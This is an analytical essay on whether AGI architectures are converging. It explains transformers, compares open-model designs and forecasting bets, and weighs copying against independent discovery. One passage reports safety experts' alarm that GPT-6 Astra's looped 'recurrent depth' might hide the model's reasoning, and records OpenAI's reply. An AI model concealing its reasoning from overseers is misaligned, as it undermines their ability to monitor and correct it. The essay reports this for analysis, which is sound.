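# Is the Design Space for AGI Converging? How to Judge Claims That the Main Architectural Options Are Known

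## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, including learning new kinds of work. Some forecasters believe researchers already know, in outline, how to build it. In their view, only a few designs are still plausible, the parts for those designs exist, and most are public. Building AGI would then take only engineering and money. It would come soon, and many developers could build it once the first had.

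Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave a strong version of this view in spring 2026. He told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate about how far text models can go was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI." OpenAI had just shut down its video generator, Sora, partly to save computing power for its GPT models. When Kantrowitz asked whether the company might miss something by concentrating on one line of models, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes." Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees with Brockman's view. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, he says, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT). Investors have given his startup, AMI Labs, over $1 billion to try a different approach.

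Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Few architectures for AGI remain plausible.
2. Researchers know the components of those architectures, and most of the components are public.
3. What remains is to combine, scale and tune them.
4. Therefore AGI needs no further major idea.
5. Therefore, once one developer has AGI, others can reproduce it.

The essay *Is the cat out of the bag*, adapted by its author from an April 2025 memo, states the argument carefully. It denies that anyone has the recipe for AGI and claims only that the range of achievable designs "is narrowing." On copying, it argues that anyone who expects one front-runner to reach AGI must also expect others to follow "in relatively short order," but it leaves open whether the front-runner will get there.

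### How a language model works

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the network does. It is made up of units arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

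Training is the search for good weights, which start out random. The training software feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the right answer, and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process, so the network ends up following rules that nobody wrote down.

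Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations all this takes. A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Developers have since used far more. OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do this arithmetic), according to an OpenAI researcher whose remarks appear in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

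Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at every position in an enormous body of text. The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this well because a program can check the result. Transformer credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, though most of what the models know still comes from pretraining. Developers then adjust the model's manner and usability, and add an agent harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

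The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the architecture underneath nearly all large language models. Its central operation is attention, a weighted look-up over earlier words. For example, a model might be processing the word "it" in "The cup slid off the shelf and it shattered." The model represents each word so far as a list of numbers. It computes a query from the list for "it" and a key from the list for each earlier word, then compares the query with each key to get a score. The model turns each score *s* into a weight by dividing e^*s* by the sum of e^*s* over all the words. If "cup" scores 3, "shelf" 1 and "slid" 0, and we ignore the other words, the weights are about 84% for "cup," 11% for "shelf" and 4% for "slid."

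The model then takes a third list from each word, called its value, mixes the values in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the numbers for "it." Those numbers now carry mostly information about a cup, which makes "shattered" a more likely next word. Attention thus returns a blend of entries, unlike an ordinary dictionary look-up, which returns only one. The model learns to produce useful queries, keys and values during training, without being given the rule that pronouns refer back to nouns.

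After the attention step, a small network processes each position separately. The two steps repeat through dozens of layers, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Earlier language models, such as LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, read one word at a time and carried forward a summary of fixed size. A transformer can look back at every earlier word directly, and in training it can process all positions at once. However, attention compares every word with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length.

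### Architecture, recipe and design

People who argue about AGI designs often use the same word for quite different things. A bicycle helps to keep them apart.

| Term | Meaning | For a bicycle | For an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Component | One replaceable part of a system | A brake, a chain | An attention layer, a memory store, a training stage |
| Architecture | The structure of a model: which operations it performs on its inputs and how they connect, apart from the values learned in training | Two wheels in line, with pedals that drive the rear one through a chain | The transformer |
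| Training recipe | Everything besides architecture that produces a model: data, objectives, order of stages, optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and settings | The choice of steel, the order of the welds, the heat of the oven | Which text to pretrain on, which tasks to practice afterwards, and for how long |
| Paradigm | A broad approach shared by many architectures | Pedal power, as against engines | Deep learning (training many-layered neural networks), as against hand-written symbolic rules |
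| Design space | The set of all systems that can be made by choosing among the options considered for each component | With four frames, three gear systems and two brakes on the list, 24 bicycles | Every combination of the memory methods, training stages and layers under consideration |
| Finished design | A specification complete enough that a competent team with the resources could build the working system from it | Full drawings, tolerances and welding instructions | The same for AGI: architecture, recipe and harness, with every setting |

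A workshop can have the list of 24 bicycles without knowing which of them ride well or how thick to make the tubes. The same is true of AI, and *Is the cat out of the bag* acknowledges that "a design space is not a complete or final design." The paper lists six possible ingredients for systems that stay coherent over long tasks and keep learning, including summaries of earlier context and periodic training of the system's history into its weights. It suggests that something like a selection from the list could perhaps solve the problem. But six ingredients allow 63 selections, and the settings for each would still have to be chosen.

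The phrase "major idea" in step 4 is also ambiguous, because an idea can be new at any of these levels. In a 2025 interview, Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former head of research Bob McGrew named three fundamental concepts: language models built on transformers, scaled-up pretraining, and reasoning. He expects that someone looking back from 2035 will find no new fundamental concepts beyond these. Of the three, reasoning, in which a model learns to work through a problem before it answers, came from a change to the training recipe, so an observer in 2022 who watched only for new architectures would have missed it.

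The skeptics also disagree about the level. LeCun wants a different architecture and training objective, within deep learning. Yuan Cao of the startup Unreasonable Labs wants to join language models to symbolic procedures, which mixes paradigms. Jerry Tworek, who helped create OpenAI's reasoning models, regards deep learning as "done" and wants AI systems to learn in simulations of human work, according to The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*. His proposal is mostly about the recipe. Anyone who asserts step 4 should say which of these changes would refute it if the change proved necessary.

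It would also have to prove necessary, not just useful. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting that there is another architecture to find that would be as large a gain as transformers were over LSTMs. Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, reads this as a concession. But a commenter on Marcus's site who had watched the whole interview objected that Altman did not say AGI needs the new architecture. According to the commenter, Altman expects AGI within two years and thinks AGI will help find the next breakthrough. If so, Altman's bet is compatible with step 4.

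Whether step 4 is true depends on how AGI is defined. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." He believes that OpenAI has reached it but leaves users to decide, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If he is right, step 4 is already true and little is left to argue about. A definition that includes learning new kinds of work is harder to meet. The MLSysBook textbook chapter *AGI Systems* lists continuous learning among the features that distinguish AGI from narrow AI. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that continuous learning "has not been cracked yet," according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026).

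### Why steps 4 and 5 are separate conclusions

Step 4 is about what remains to be discovered, and step 5 is about who can follow. Either can be true without the other, though people tend to accept or reject them together.

McGrew says that no fundamental concept is missing, but that the remaining refinements are extremely hard. He adds that people outside the leading laboratories probably no longer see the refinements in reasoning that insiders see. If AGI takes a great many unpublished refinements and a very large training run, hardly anyone will be able to copy it, even though no major idea was missing.

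Even if a major idea is missing, it may spread quickly once somebody has it. McGrew says that OpenAI worked on reasoning for years, and that it then reached Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in "just a few months." Someone in 2021 could therefore have been right to predict that labs would copy new ideas quickly, but wrong to say that the list of ideas was complete.

The two conclusions also depend on different premises. Step 4 follows only if step 2 covers the components that AGI needs, which is a much stronger claim than that we know the components of today's best systems. Step 5 requires that followers can acquire the practical know-how and pay for the hardware, and neither condition appears in steps 1 to 3. But step 5 does not require step 1, because a design that surprised everyone could still be easy to copy.

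### What turns on the answer

Forecasts of when AGI arrives depend heavily on step 4. A forecaster who accepts it can extrapolate from spending, chip production and past rates of improvement, while one who rejects it has to guess the date of a discovery, which is much harder. That date can still be near, though. Transformer reports that Hassabis sees a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing, yet *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he expects AGI within two to three years.

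The number of actors who could build AGI depends on step 5. *Is the cat out of the bag* says that most capable engineers lag the frontier "only for want of compute capital and intent," and expects both to spread. If that is right, rules written for a handful of companies will soon be outdated, but they may remain suitable for a good while if know-how turns out to be hard to acquire.

Limits on computing hardware, such as export controls on advanced chips, depend on both. If the first AGI resembles today's systems and needs a training run of comparable size, scarce chips would hold back most would-be copiers until computing became cheap enough for them. But some researchers expect the missing piece to be a learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, that runs on far less hardware. Chip limits would do little to stop such an algorithm from spreading. So doubting step 4 may be a reason to trust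 hardware controls less, and it is no reason to feel safer about proliferation.

A judge of the argument therefore has these questions to answer, in this order:

1. How alike are today's leading systems, at each level from paradigm down to training recipe?
2. Why are they alike? Developers may have found the best design, or they may share the same chips, staff and habits. (Sakana AI (2026), whose technology chief Llion Jones co-invented the transformer, would find it surprising if no major breakthroughs were left.)
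3. How much does the choice of architecture change performance?
4. Are the known components enough for AGI, continual learning included?
5. How did earlier claims that the main options were known turn out?
6. How far is a known design space from a finished design?
7. Who could reproduce a finished design, how soon and at what cost?
8. What probability does each of the two conclusions deserve?

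## How alike today's AI systems are at each level of design

Whether AI designs are converging depends on whether one compares their architecture or their training. Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2025, uses a scaled-up version of DeepSeek V3's architecture, and the two models are nearly identical layer by layer. But *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with the Muon optimizer instead of the more usual AdamW.

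Anyone who claims convergence therefore has to say at which level. The table below compares two pairs of models at five levels of design. The second pair, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5, came out within a week of each other in February 2026.

| Level | Question to ask | Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3.5 and GLM-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Learning method | Where do the weights come from? | Gradient descent in both | Gradient descent in both |
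| 2. Architecture family | Is it a transformer? | Yes, both | GLM-5 is; Qwen3.5 depends on the definition |
| 3. Choices inside each layer | Which kind of attention, and which feed-forward network? | Nearly the same | Different attention, similar feed-forward networks |
| 4. Training recipe | Which data, stages and optimizer? | Different optimizers | Each company's own data and stages |
| 5. Whole system | Which harness surrounds the model? | Whichever the user picks | Whichever the user picks |

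Every system in this section learns by gradient descent, and LeCun's proposed alternative would too. Anyone can download these four models and run them in the same harness, so any differences between them at the fifth level come from how users set them up.

The first step of the argument, that few architectures for AGI remain plausible, concerns levels two and three, as does most of the public evidence.

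### What has changed little since GPT-2

Much of that evidence comes from Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher who draws diagrams of open-weight models (those whose trained weights anyone can download). In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka (2025) compared GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 and remarked on how similar their structures still are. All three alternate attention with a feed-forward network, the small network applied at each position, through dozens of layers.

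Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, has since tallied the attention designs of 138 models. All but one use self-attention, the transformer's defining mechanism, which looks up information from earlier words. The exception is xLSTM 7B, a modern relative of the LSTM.

The 138 entries are not independent, though. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, the collection behind the tally, includes Ember-1, which Fireworks made by training Kimi K3 further, and Arete, which Nous Research made from Alibaba's Qwen3.8, so the tally counts those designs twice. Raschka also chooses which models to include. Still, only one of the 138 entries lacks self-attention, and no plausible correction for copies would change the finding at level two.

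### Parts that became standard

Inside the layers, developers have replaced most of GPT-2's parts, and for several years they mostly chose the same replacements.

One replacement concerns word order. Attention on its own ignores it: if someone shuffled the earlier words, the scores would not change. GPT-2 handled this by adding a learned list of numbers for each absolute position. Rotary position embedding, which most developers had adopted by 2024, instead turns each query and key through an angle proportional to its position. Suppose the angle is 10° per position. The query at position 7 turns by 70° and the key at position 4 by 40°, and the score between them depends only on the 30° difference. It would be the same for positions 107 and 104. The model thus gets distance between words directly and does not have to work it out from two absolute positions. (Real models split each query and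 key into many pairs of numbers and turn the pairs at different speeds.)

Another concerns memory. A transformer runs attention several times in parallel within each layer, and each of these parallel copies, or heads, has its own queries, keys and values. While generating text, the model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it need not recompute them. This store, the KV cache, grows with every token. Developers shrink it in two main ways:

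- In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. With four heads in two groups, the cache halves.
- In multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, the model compresses keys and values into a shorter list before storing them and expands the list again when it needs them.

In Raschka's tally, 96 of the 138 models belong to the grouped family and 36 to the latent family. Only four, including GPT-2 itself, use GPT-2's original form as their main mechanism.

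The last big replacement is mixture of experts. Instead of one feed-forward network per layer, the model has many, called experts, and a small router scores them for each token and runs only the best-scoring few. DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts in each such layer. It runs eight that the router picks and one more that is always on, so it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. This lets the model store a lot of knowledge while using fairly little computation for each word. Kimi K3, from July 2026, uses a smaller share of its network, with 16 of 896 routed experts and 104 billion of 2.8 trillion parameters active per token.

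Designs can also diverge again after a standard forms. Kimi K3 has no position encoding, and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling uses a learned adjustment for distance instead of rotary positions. *Rethinking the Primitives* (2026) argues that most of the transformer's standard parts remain in use because they work and revisiting them takes substantial resources, and that nobody has proved them optimal. One replacement it describes is GeoNorm, a way of adding each layer's result to the running total. A small released model, Olala v1.0 Mini, already used GeoNorm by November 2026.

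### What still differs in 2026

Most of the present variety exists because full attention (attention to every earlier token) takes a great deal of computing resources when a model works through a million tokens of code or documents. Developers agree that they need to reduce this, but they have chosen different ways to do it.

The simplest is the sliding window. Some layers attend only to the most recent text, and a few "global" layers attend to everything. Google's Gemma 3 has five windowed layers for each global one, with a window of 1,024 tokens. At the end of a 100,000-token document, a windowed layer makes about a hundredth as many comparisons as a global one. Meta, Xiaomi and Google use versions of this in their largest 2026 open models.

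Sparse attention keeps all the earlier text available but uses only part of it at each step. In DeepSeek's version, a scoring step that takes little compute (the indexer) ranks all earlier positions, and the full attention calculation then covers only the top 2,048 or so. A token that the indexer skips now may still be picked at the next step, whereas a windowed layer can no longer attend to a token once it falls outside the window. The method entered Raschka's gallery with DeepSeek V3.2 in December 2025. About a year later it appeared in 14 models from eight developers, including Z.ai's GLM-5, Tencent's Hy4 and Mistral Large 4.

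Hybrid architectures go further and replace most attention layers with a different mechanism. In Qwen3.5, 45 of the 60 layers use Gated DeltaNet, which carries forward a memory of fixed size, much like an LSTM. At each token, the layer compares what its memory returns for the token's key with the new value and corrects part of the difference. If the memory returns 3, the new value is 5, and the correction strength is one half, the memory will return 4 for that key next time. A separate gate controls how fast old contents fade. Raschka (2026) explains in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that every fourth layer still uses attention because this memory retrieves exact details less reliably. Alibaba first tried the design in a side branch of its Qwen series and then moved it into the main line.

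This saves a lot of memory. Kimi K3 has 69 layers of a similar kind and 24 of latent attention. According to the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, Kimi K3's cache takes 27 KB per token and would take 105 KB if all 93 layers used latent attention. For a text of a million tokens, that is roughly 27 GB instead of 105 GB.

Developers also combine these remedies. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps the 69 recurrent layers and switches the other 24 to DeepSeek's sparse attention. MiniMax still used full attention in every layer of its M2.5 model in February 2026, but switched to its own sparse method in June.

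It is unclear how much this variety counts against the first step of the argument. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka observes that nearly every new part in that model is a more efficient version of an old one. The single exception, a change to how layers pass results along, adds about 4% to the cost of training for a small gain in quality. A defender of the argument can fairly say that developers agree on what to compute and disagree about how to compute it efficiently. But cost limits how much text a model can process at once, and therefore how long it can work on a task, so some of these efficiency gains may matter for AGI.

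Looped transformers run some or all of their layers more than once. Nanbeige 4.2, a 4-billion-parameter model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, so it does the work of 44 layers but stores the weights of only 22. Raschka explains that this saves memory but not computation, and that Nanbeige's developers found little benefit in more than two passes. *Recursive Transformers* traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Until the autumn of 2026, only small models used it, such as ByteDance's Ouro. On 20 November, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini (26 billion parameters), which runs its middle 12 layers three times. GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, is one of the larger open designs, with about 750 billion parameters, and runs 28 of its 78 layers twice.

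Diffusion language models are harder to classify. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion model starts with a sequence of blanks or noise and fills in many positions at once over several rounds of revision. The network that fills them in can be an ordinary transformer, in which case the model has the same architecture as the others but differs in how it generates text and in its training objective, which belongs to the recipe. People disagree about whether to call these models transformers. On the forecasting site Manifold, someone asked in *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* whether one kind of diffusion model counts as a transformer, and the answer was "Probably not." Raschka's tally has no row for diffusion models because it sorts models by their attention.

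### Counting the options

We need a number to tell whether variety is falling, because a list of differences doesn't show this. A simple one is the effective number of options, 1/Σ*p*², where *p* is the share of models that use each option. The sum Σ*p*² is the chance that two models picked at random (allowing the same one twice) use the same option. The effective number is 1.0 if ten models all use the same option and 2.0 if they split evenly between two. A rare option adds only a little, which is sensible because an option used by one unusual model should not count as much as an option used by half of them.

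The table covers ten developers and takes the largest 2026 model in Raschka's gallery from each, or the newest where sizes are about equal.

| Model | Feed-forward network | Keys and values | Remedy for long texts | Use of layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Experts | Latent | Sparse | Once |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Experts | Latent | Hybrid | Once |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Experts | Grouped | Hybrid | Once |
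| GLM-5.4 | Experts | Latent | Sparse | Looped |
| MiniMax M3.1-Flash | Experts | Grouped | Sparse | Once |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Experts | Grouped | Window | Once |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | Experts | Grouped | Window | Once |
| Mistral Large 4 | Experts | Latent | Sparse | Once |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | Experts | Grouped | Hybrid | Once |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Single network | Grouped | Window | Once |
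| **Effective number** | **1.2** | **1.9** | **2.9** | **1.2** |

For the long-text column, four models are sparse, three are hybrids and three use windows. The sum is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34, and 1/0.34 is 2.9. (Kimi K3.1 Pro combines two remedies and counts as a hybrid here, because most of its layers are recurrent.)

Convergence means a fall over time, so these figures need something to stand against. The same ten developers' largest models of 2025 were DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen3 235B, GLM-4.7, MiniMax M2, Llama 4 Maverick, MiMo-V2-Flash, Mistral Large 3, Nemotron 3 Nano and Gemma 3 27B. Raschka, in *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, gives the attention design of all but the last, which his 2025 comparison describes. Sorting them in the same way, with full attention as a fourth option for long texts, gives this:

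| Effective number of options | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feed-forward network | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Keys and values | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Remedy for long texts | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Use of layers | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| All four features together | 5.0 | 6.3 |

By this count, the largest open designs did not converge in 2026. If anything, they became slightly less alike, but the count covers only ten models, and if GLM-5.4 had not looped its layers, the last figure for 2026 would also be 5.0.

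The effective number was nearly the same in both years, at 2.8 and 2.9, but the mix of designs changed a lot. In 2025 half of the ten models used full attention in every layer, and in 2026 none did. If we had used only two categories, full attention in every layer and anything that takes less compute, the effective number would have fallen from 2.0 to 1.0, which looks like complete convergence. Both results are correct, because developers have converged on the view that full attention in every layer takes too much compute, but not on what to use instead. Anyone who quotes a figure for variety should also publish the categories, and preferably choose them before counting.

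### Recipes, and the models nobody outside can inspect

There is no comparable count at the fourth level. Raschka, in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*, says that the diagrams leave out many training details, and developers often document their data and settings poorly. But some models have the same or nearly the same architecture and were trained differently. Soofi S, a German-English model, uses the architecture of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged but was trained on a different mixture of text, totaling 26.7 trillion tokens. Nanbeige 4.1 3B has the same components as Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, apart from small differences in scale, and most of its gains over its own predecessor came from further training after pretraining. Moonshot kept the same text architecture for Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code while changing the training. Counting architectures can therefore miss much of what developers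 vary.

A worse gap is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the architectures of their flagship models. OpenAI and Google have open-weight models in the gallery, but these are far smaller than their flagships and may differ from them. Anthropic has none. The tables above therefore describe only open models, and the first AGI could well be a closed one.

GPT-6 Astra shows how little outsiders know. Two days before its release, The Information reported that it used "recurrent depth," another name for looping, and that this would hide some or all of the model's reasoning. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, describes the alarm that followed and the reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company is committed to keeping its models' written reasoning interpretable. Pachocki also said that current frontier models,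 including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in computational depth, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, from the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻. Astra could fall within that range with a modest loop or with none, and because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, outsiders can't convert the range into a number of layers.

Raschka calls looping a "tiny architectural tweak" and doubts that it hides reasoning in any special way, because a larger ordinary model would also do more of its work between written words. If he is right, Astra would still be a transformer at level two even if its loop were confirmed, and the loop would be one more option at level three. But the open record cannot rule out that closed laboratories are using something no open model has tried.

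### A claim that somebody can lose

Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of the startup MosaicML, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" would still have the best results on most benchmarks for language tasks. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the wording. Unlike most claims about convergence, the bet specifies a level of design (the second), a date and a measure of success, so one side must lose.

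It still has loopholes, and the largest is the term "Transformer-like." A commenter on Manifold asked early on whether hybrids such as Jamba count. That was a side issue then, but three of the ten models in the table are now hybrids. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* uses a stricter definition. It requires attention layers to do most of the mixing of information between tokens, but it accepts linear attention, a variant that needs less computation than standard attention. Kimi K3.1 Pro passes because its recurrent layers are a form of linear attention. If only standard attention counted, 24 of its 93 layers would qualify and it would fail. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 12 attention layers and 48 of a recurrent type called Mamba-2, so by a count of layers attention does a fifth of the mixing, which is too little to pass. But some researchers regard Mamba as a special case of linear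 attention too, and on that view Nemotron would pass.

The word "most" is also unclear, because the bet does not list the benchmarks. If the leading model is closed, a judge may have to rely on its owner's description of the architecture. Manifold's similar question about language modeling at least specifies that transformers win if the contest is too close to call, since nothing would have clearly surpassed them.

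With less than four weeks left, Frankle looks very likely to win under any ordinary interpretation of the bet. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 19 forecasters put the chance at 98% on a very similar question opened in 2024. Traders in Manifold's play-money market on the bet itself have been much less sure, at 56% in one reading and 64% in a later one. Those prices may be out of date, and traders may partly be unsure how a judge would treat hybrids. A win would show that attention kept its place at level two, but not whether choices within the layers are narrowing.

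Forecasters could use the table for that. They would take the largest model with a public architecture that each of the same ten developers releases in 2027, sort the ten models by the same four features, and agree in advance to classify a mixed design by what most of its layers use. Someone who believes the open design space is narrowing should be willing to bet that the effective number of combinations will be below 5.0, the figure for 2025.

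## Why the systems are alike

If ten developers each chose independently between two equally good designs, as if by tossing coins, all ten would choose the same one about once in 512 tries (2 × ½¹⁰). Their agreement would therefore be strong evidence that the designs were not equally good. But if one developer chose and the other nine copied, all ten would agree whichever design the first developer picked, so their agreement would be no evidence of its quality.

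The first step of the argument is that few architectures for AGI remain plausible. The similarity of today's models supports this step only to the extent that developers arrived at their designs independently. At least four causes could have made the models similar, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Cause | How it works | What we should then see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent discovery | Separate groups try many designs and keep what works | Groups with different chips, customers and reading end up with the same design |
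| Copying | Developers take up designs that others have published | Adoption follows publication, and arbitrary details match as well as useful ones |
| Shared hardware and software | Designs that run fast on existing chips get more testing and more improvement | Designs agree on whatever suits the chips, and rivals look better per arithmetic operation than per hour of training |
| Investors and customers | Money goes to designs that sell now | Designs agree on what buyers notice, and all lack what buyers don't ask for |

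Kimi K2 resembles DeepSeek V3 even in arbitrary choices because Moonshot built on DeepSeek's published design. Several other developers have adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, so together they and DeepSeek are evidence of only one independent discovery. MiniMax developed its own sparse method, which is a better candidate for a second discovery, although DeepSeek's version had been public for half a year by then.

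When developers copy a design from one another, its wide adoption is still some evidence that it beat the available alternatives. A developer that adopts someone else's attention mechanism, for example, has usually compared it with the one it had. But wide adoption is not evidence about designs that nobody tried.

### Counting repeated inventions

Biologists face a similar problem when two species share a trait, because the species may have inherited it from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, applied the biologists' approach to AI and catalogued 14 traits that were each invented three to five times, by different research groups working on different applications. Spiro counted five inventions each of attention, gating (in which a learned signal controls how much information passes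 through) and normalization (which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep them in a workable range).

Spiro also made a stricter count, requiring origins to have different application domains and no shared authors. Attention, gating and normalization each kept four origins. Even this count is generous, because three of the four origins of gating are in language processing and three of the four for normalization are in computer vision, and researchers in the same field can be expected to know each other's work.

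The comparison with biology is weaker still. Spiro treats about 20 major research groups as separate lineages and calculates that convergence per lineage is some 50,000 times as intense in AI as in nature. Most of that figure comes from the difference in the number of lineages. Four inventions among 20 groups is 0.2 per lineage, and four among a million species is 0.000004, which gives a ratio of 50,000. The 20 groups are also not separate in the way species are, since they read the same preprints, attend the same conferences and hire each other's staff. Spiro acknowledges this and calls the counts upper bounds.

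A catalogue of repeats also leaves out every idea that only one or two groups had, and we would need those ideas to judge how many remain. Spiro estimates the number another way, by fitting an S-shaped growth curve to 125 named architectures from 2012 to 2024. This kind of curve always has a ceiling, whatever the data. Here the ceiling is about 142, which would mean that researchers have already found 88% of all architectures. That leaves room for only 17 more, fewer than the 19 new ones Spiro counts in 2021 alone.

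Another part of the same study favors discovery over habit. Spiro collected 568 published experiments in which researchers removed one component from a model and measured the change. Performance got worse in 68% of them, stayed about the same in 19% and improved in 13%. (A language model extracted most of the data from the papers, and the smaller set that Spiro gathered by hand contained no improvements.) So most components help the models they are in. However, developers tune the rest of a model around its existing components, so removing one can hurt performance even if an alternative would work better.

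### Three agent harnesses

*The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (Dai, 2026) separated the causes more carefully, though for agent harnesses rather than models. Dai read the source code of three open harnesses at fixed versions, along with their change histories. Their designers had started with opposed philosophies. LangChain's deepagents came with everything built in. Pi, from the small company Earendil, had four tools and a very short prompt. In DeepSeek's DSH, everything is a plug-in, including the main loop. Over time, deepagents dropped much of its built-in guidance, while Pi added crash recovery and a long catalogue of individual models' quirks.

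Dai found five elements in all three:

- a main loop that is small, or that the harness borrows from other software
- a record of the session that the harness adds to and, in the stronger versions, never overwrites
- the quirks of particular models stored as data
- short descriptions in the prompt, with the full text loaded only when the model needs it
- defined places where users can attach extensions.

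Some of this looks like independent discovery. Pi's developers adopted the session record to recover from crashes, while deepagents' developers adopted it because saving the whole history at each step used a lot of resources. When different problems lead to the same solution, the solution probably has some merit of its own. Other elements spread by imitation, since both projects are public and their developers know of each other's work. DSH uses Pi's published package for connecting to model providers. Dai read DSH last to check the pattern from the first two systems, but the part borrowed from Pi was bound to match, so it could not test the pattern.

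Dai argues that the conclusion holds even if the systems were not designed independently, because the same designs recur under the same pressure however they spread. That is reasonable as advice to people building a coding harness, which is what Dai offers. It doesn't apply to AGI, where the pressure may be different.

None of the three harnesses in the study, for example, keeps a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it. Dai's explanation is that all three serve a developer at a terminal, who doesn't need such a record. Selection by customers predicts this kind of shared gap, so the gap doesn't show that agents in general can do without such records. Three harnesses and one analyst are limited evidence, and Dai drew the five elements from the first two harnesses while reading them, which makes the list less reliable than one fixed in advance.

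### How copying distorts an estimate of what is left

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and counting the marked ones in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for ideas, at least as an illustration. The numbers below are invented.

Group A finds 20 useful design ideas, group B finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. B has therefore found half of A's ideas. If B has also found half of all the ideas there are, its 25 imply a total of 50:

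20 × 25 / 10 = 50

Together the groups have 20 + 25 − 10 = 35 different ideas, so 15 remain unseen.

Now let B have copied 5 of the 10 shared ideas from A, and assume that it would not have found them by itself. B's own finds fall to 20, of which 5 are on A's list. On its own, B found only a quarter of A's ideas, and the estimate becomes

20 × 20 / 5 = 80

The groups still have 35 ideas between them, so 45 remain unseen. Copying accounted for half of the overlap, and correcting for it triples the number of ideas still to find. (If B would have found some of the five anyway, the total lies between 50 and 80.)

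Even 80 is probably too low. The formula assumes that every idea is equally easy to find, but some research ideas are far harder to find than others. If another 100 ideas required tools that neither group has, both groups would miss all of them, and the formula would still give 80 when the true total was 180. Smaller differences in difficulty also lower the estimate, though by less, because both groups tend to find the easy ideas and their lists overlap more than they would by chance.

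The estimate shifts the other way when a group deliberately avoids what others are doing. Sakana AI encourages its researchers to work only on things that wouldn't happen without them, and a group that follows this rule will have few ideas in common with other groups. But most groups don't follow it, and most also use the same chips.

### Hardware, habit and lock-in

Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are the main example. By 1989 researchers had convolutional networks (a design for images) and backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each weight. Yet the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that such networks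 need, while graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be good at them. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team managed the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

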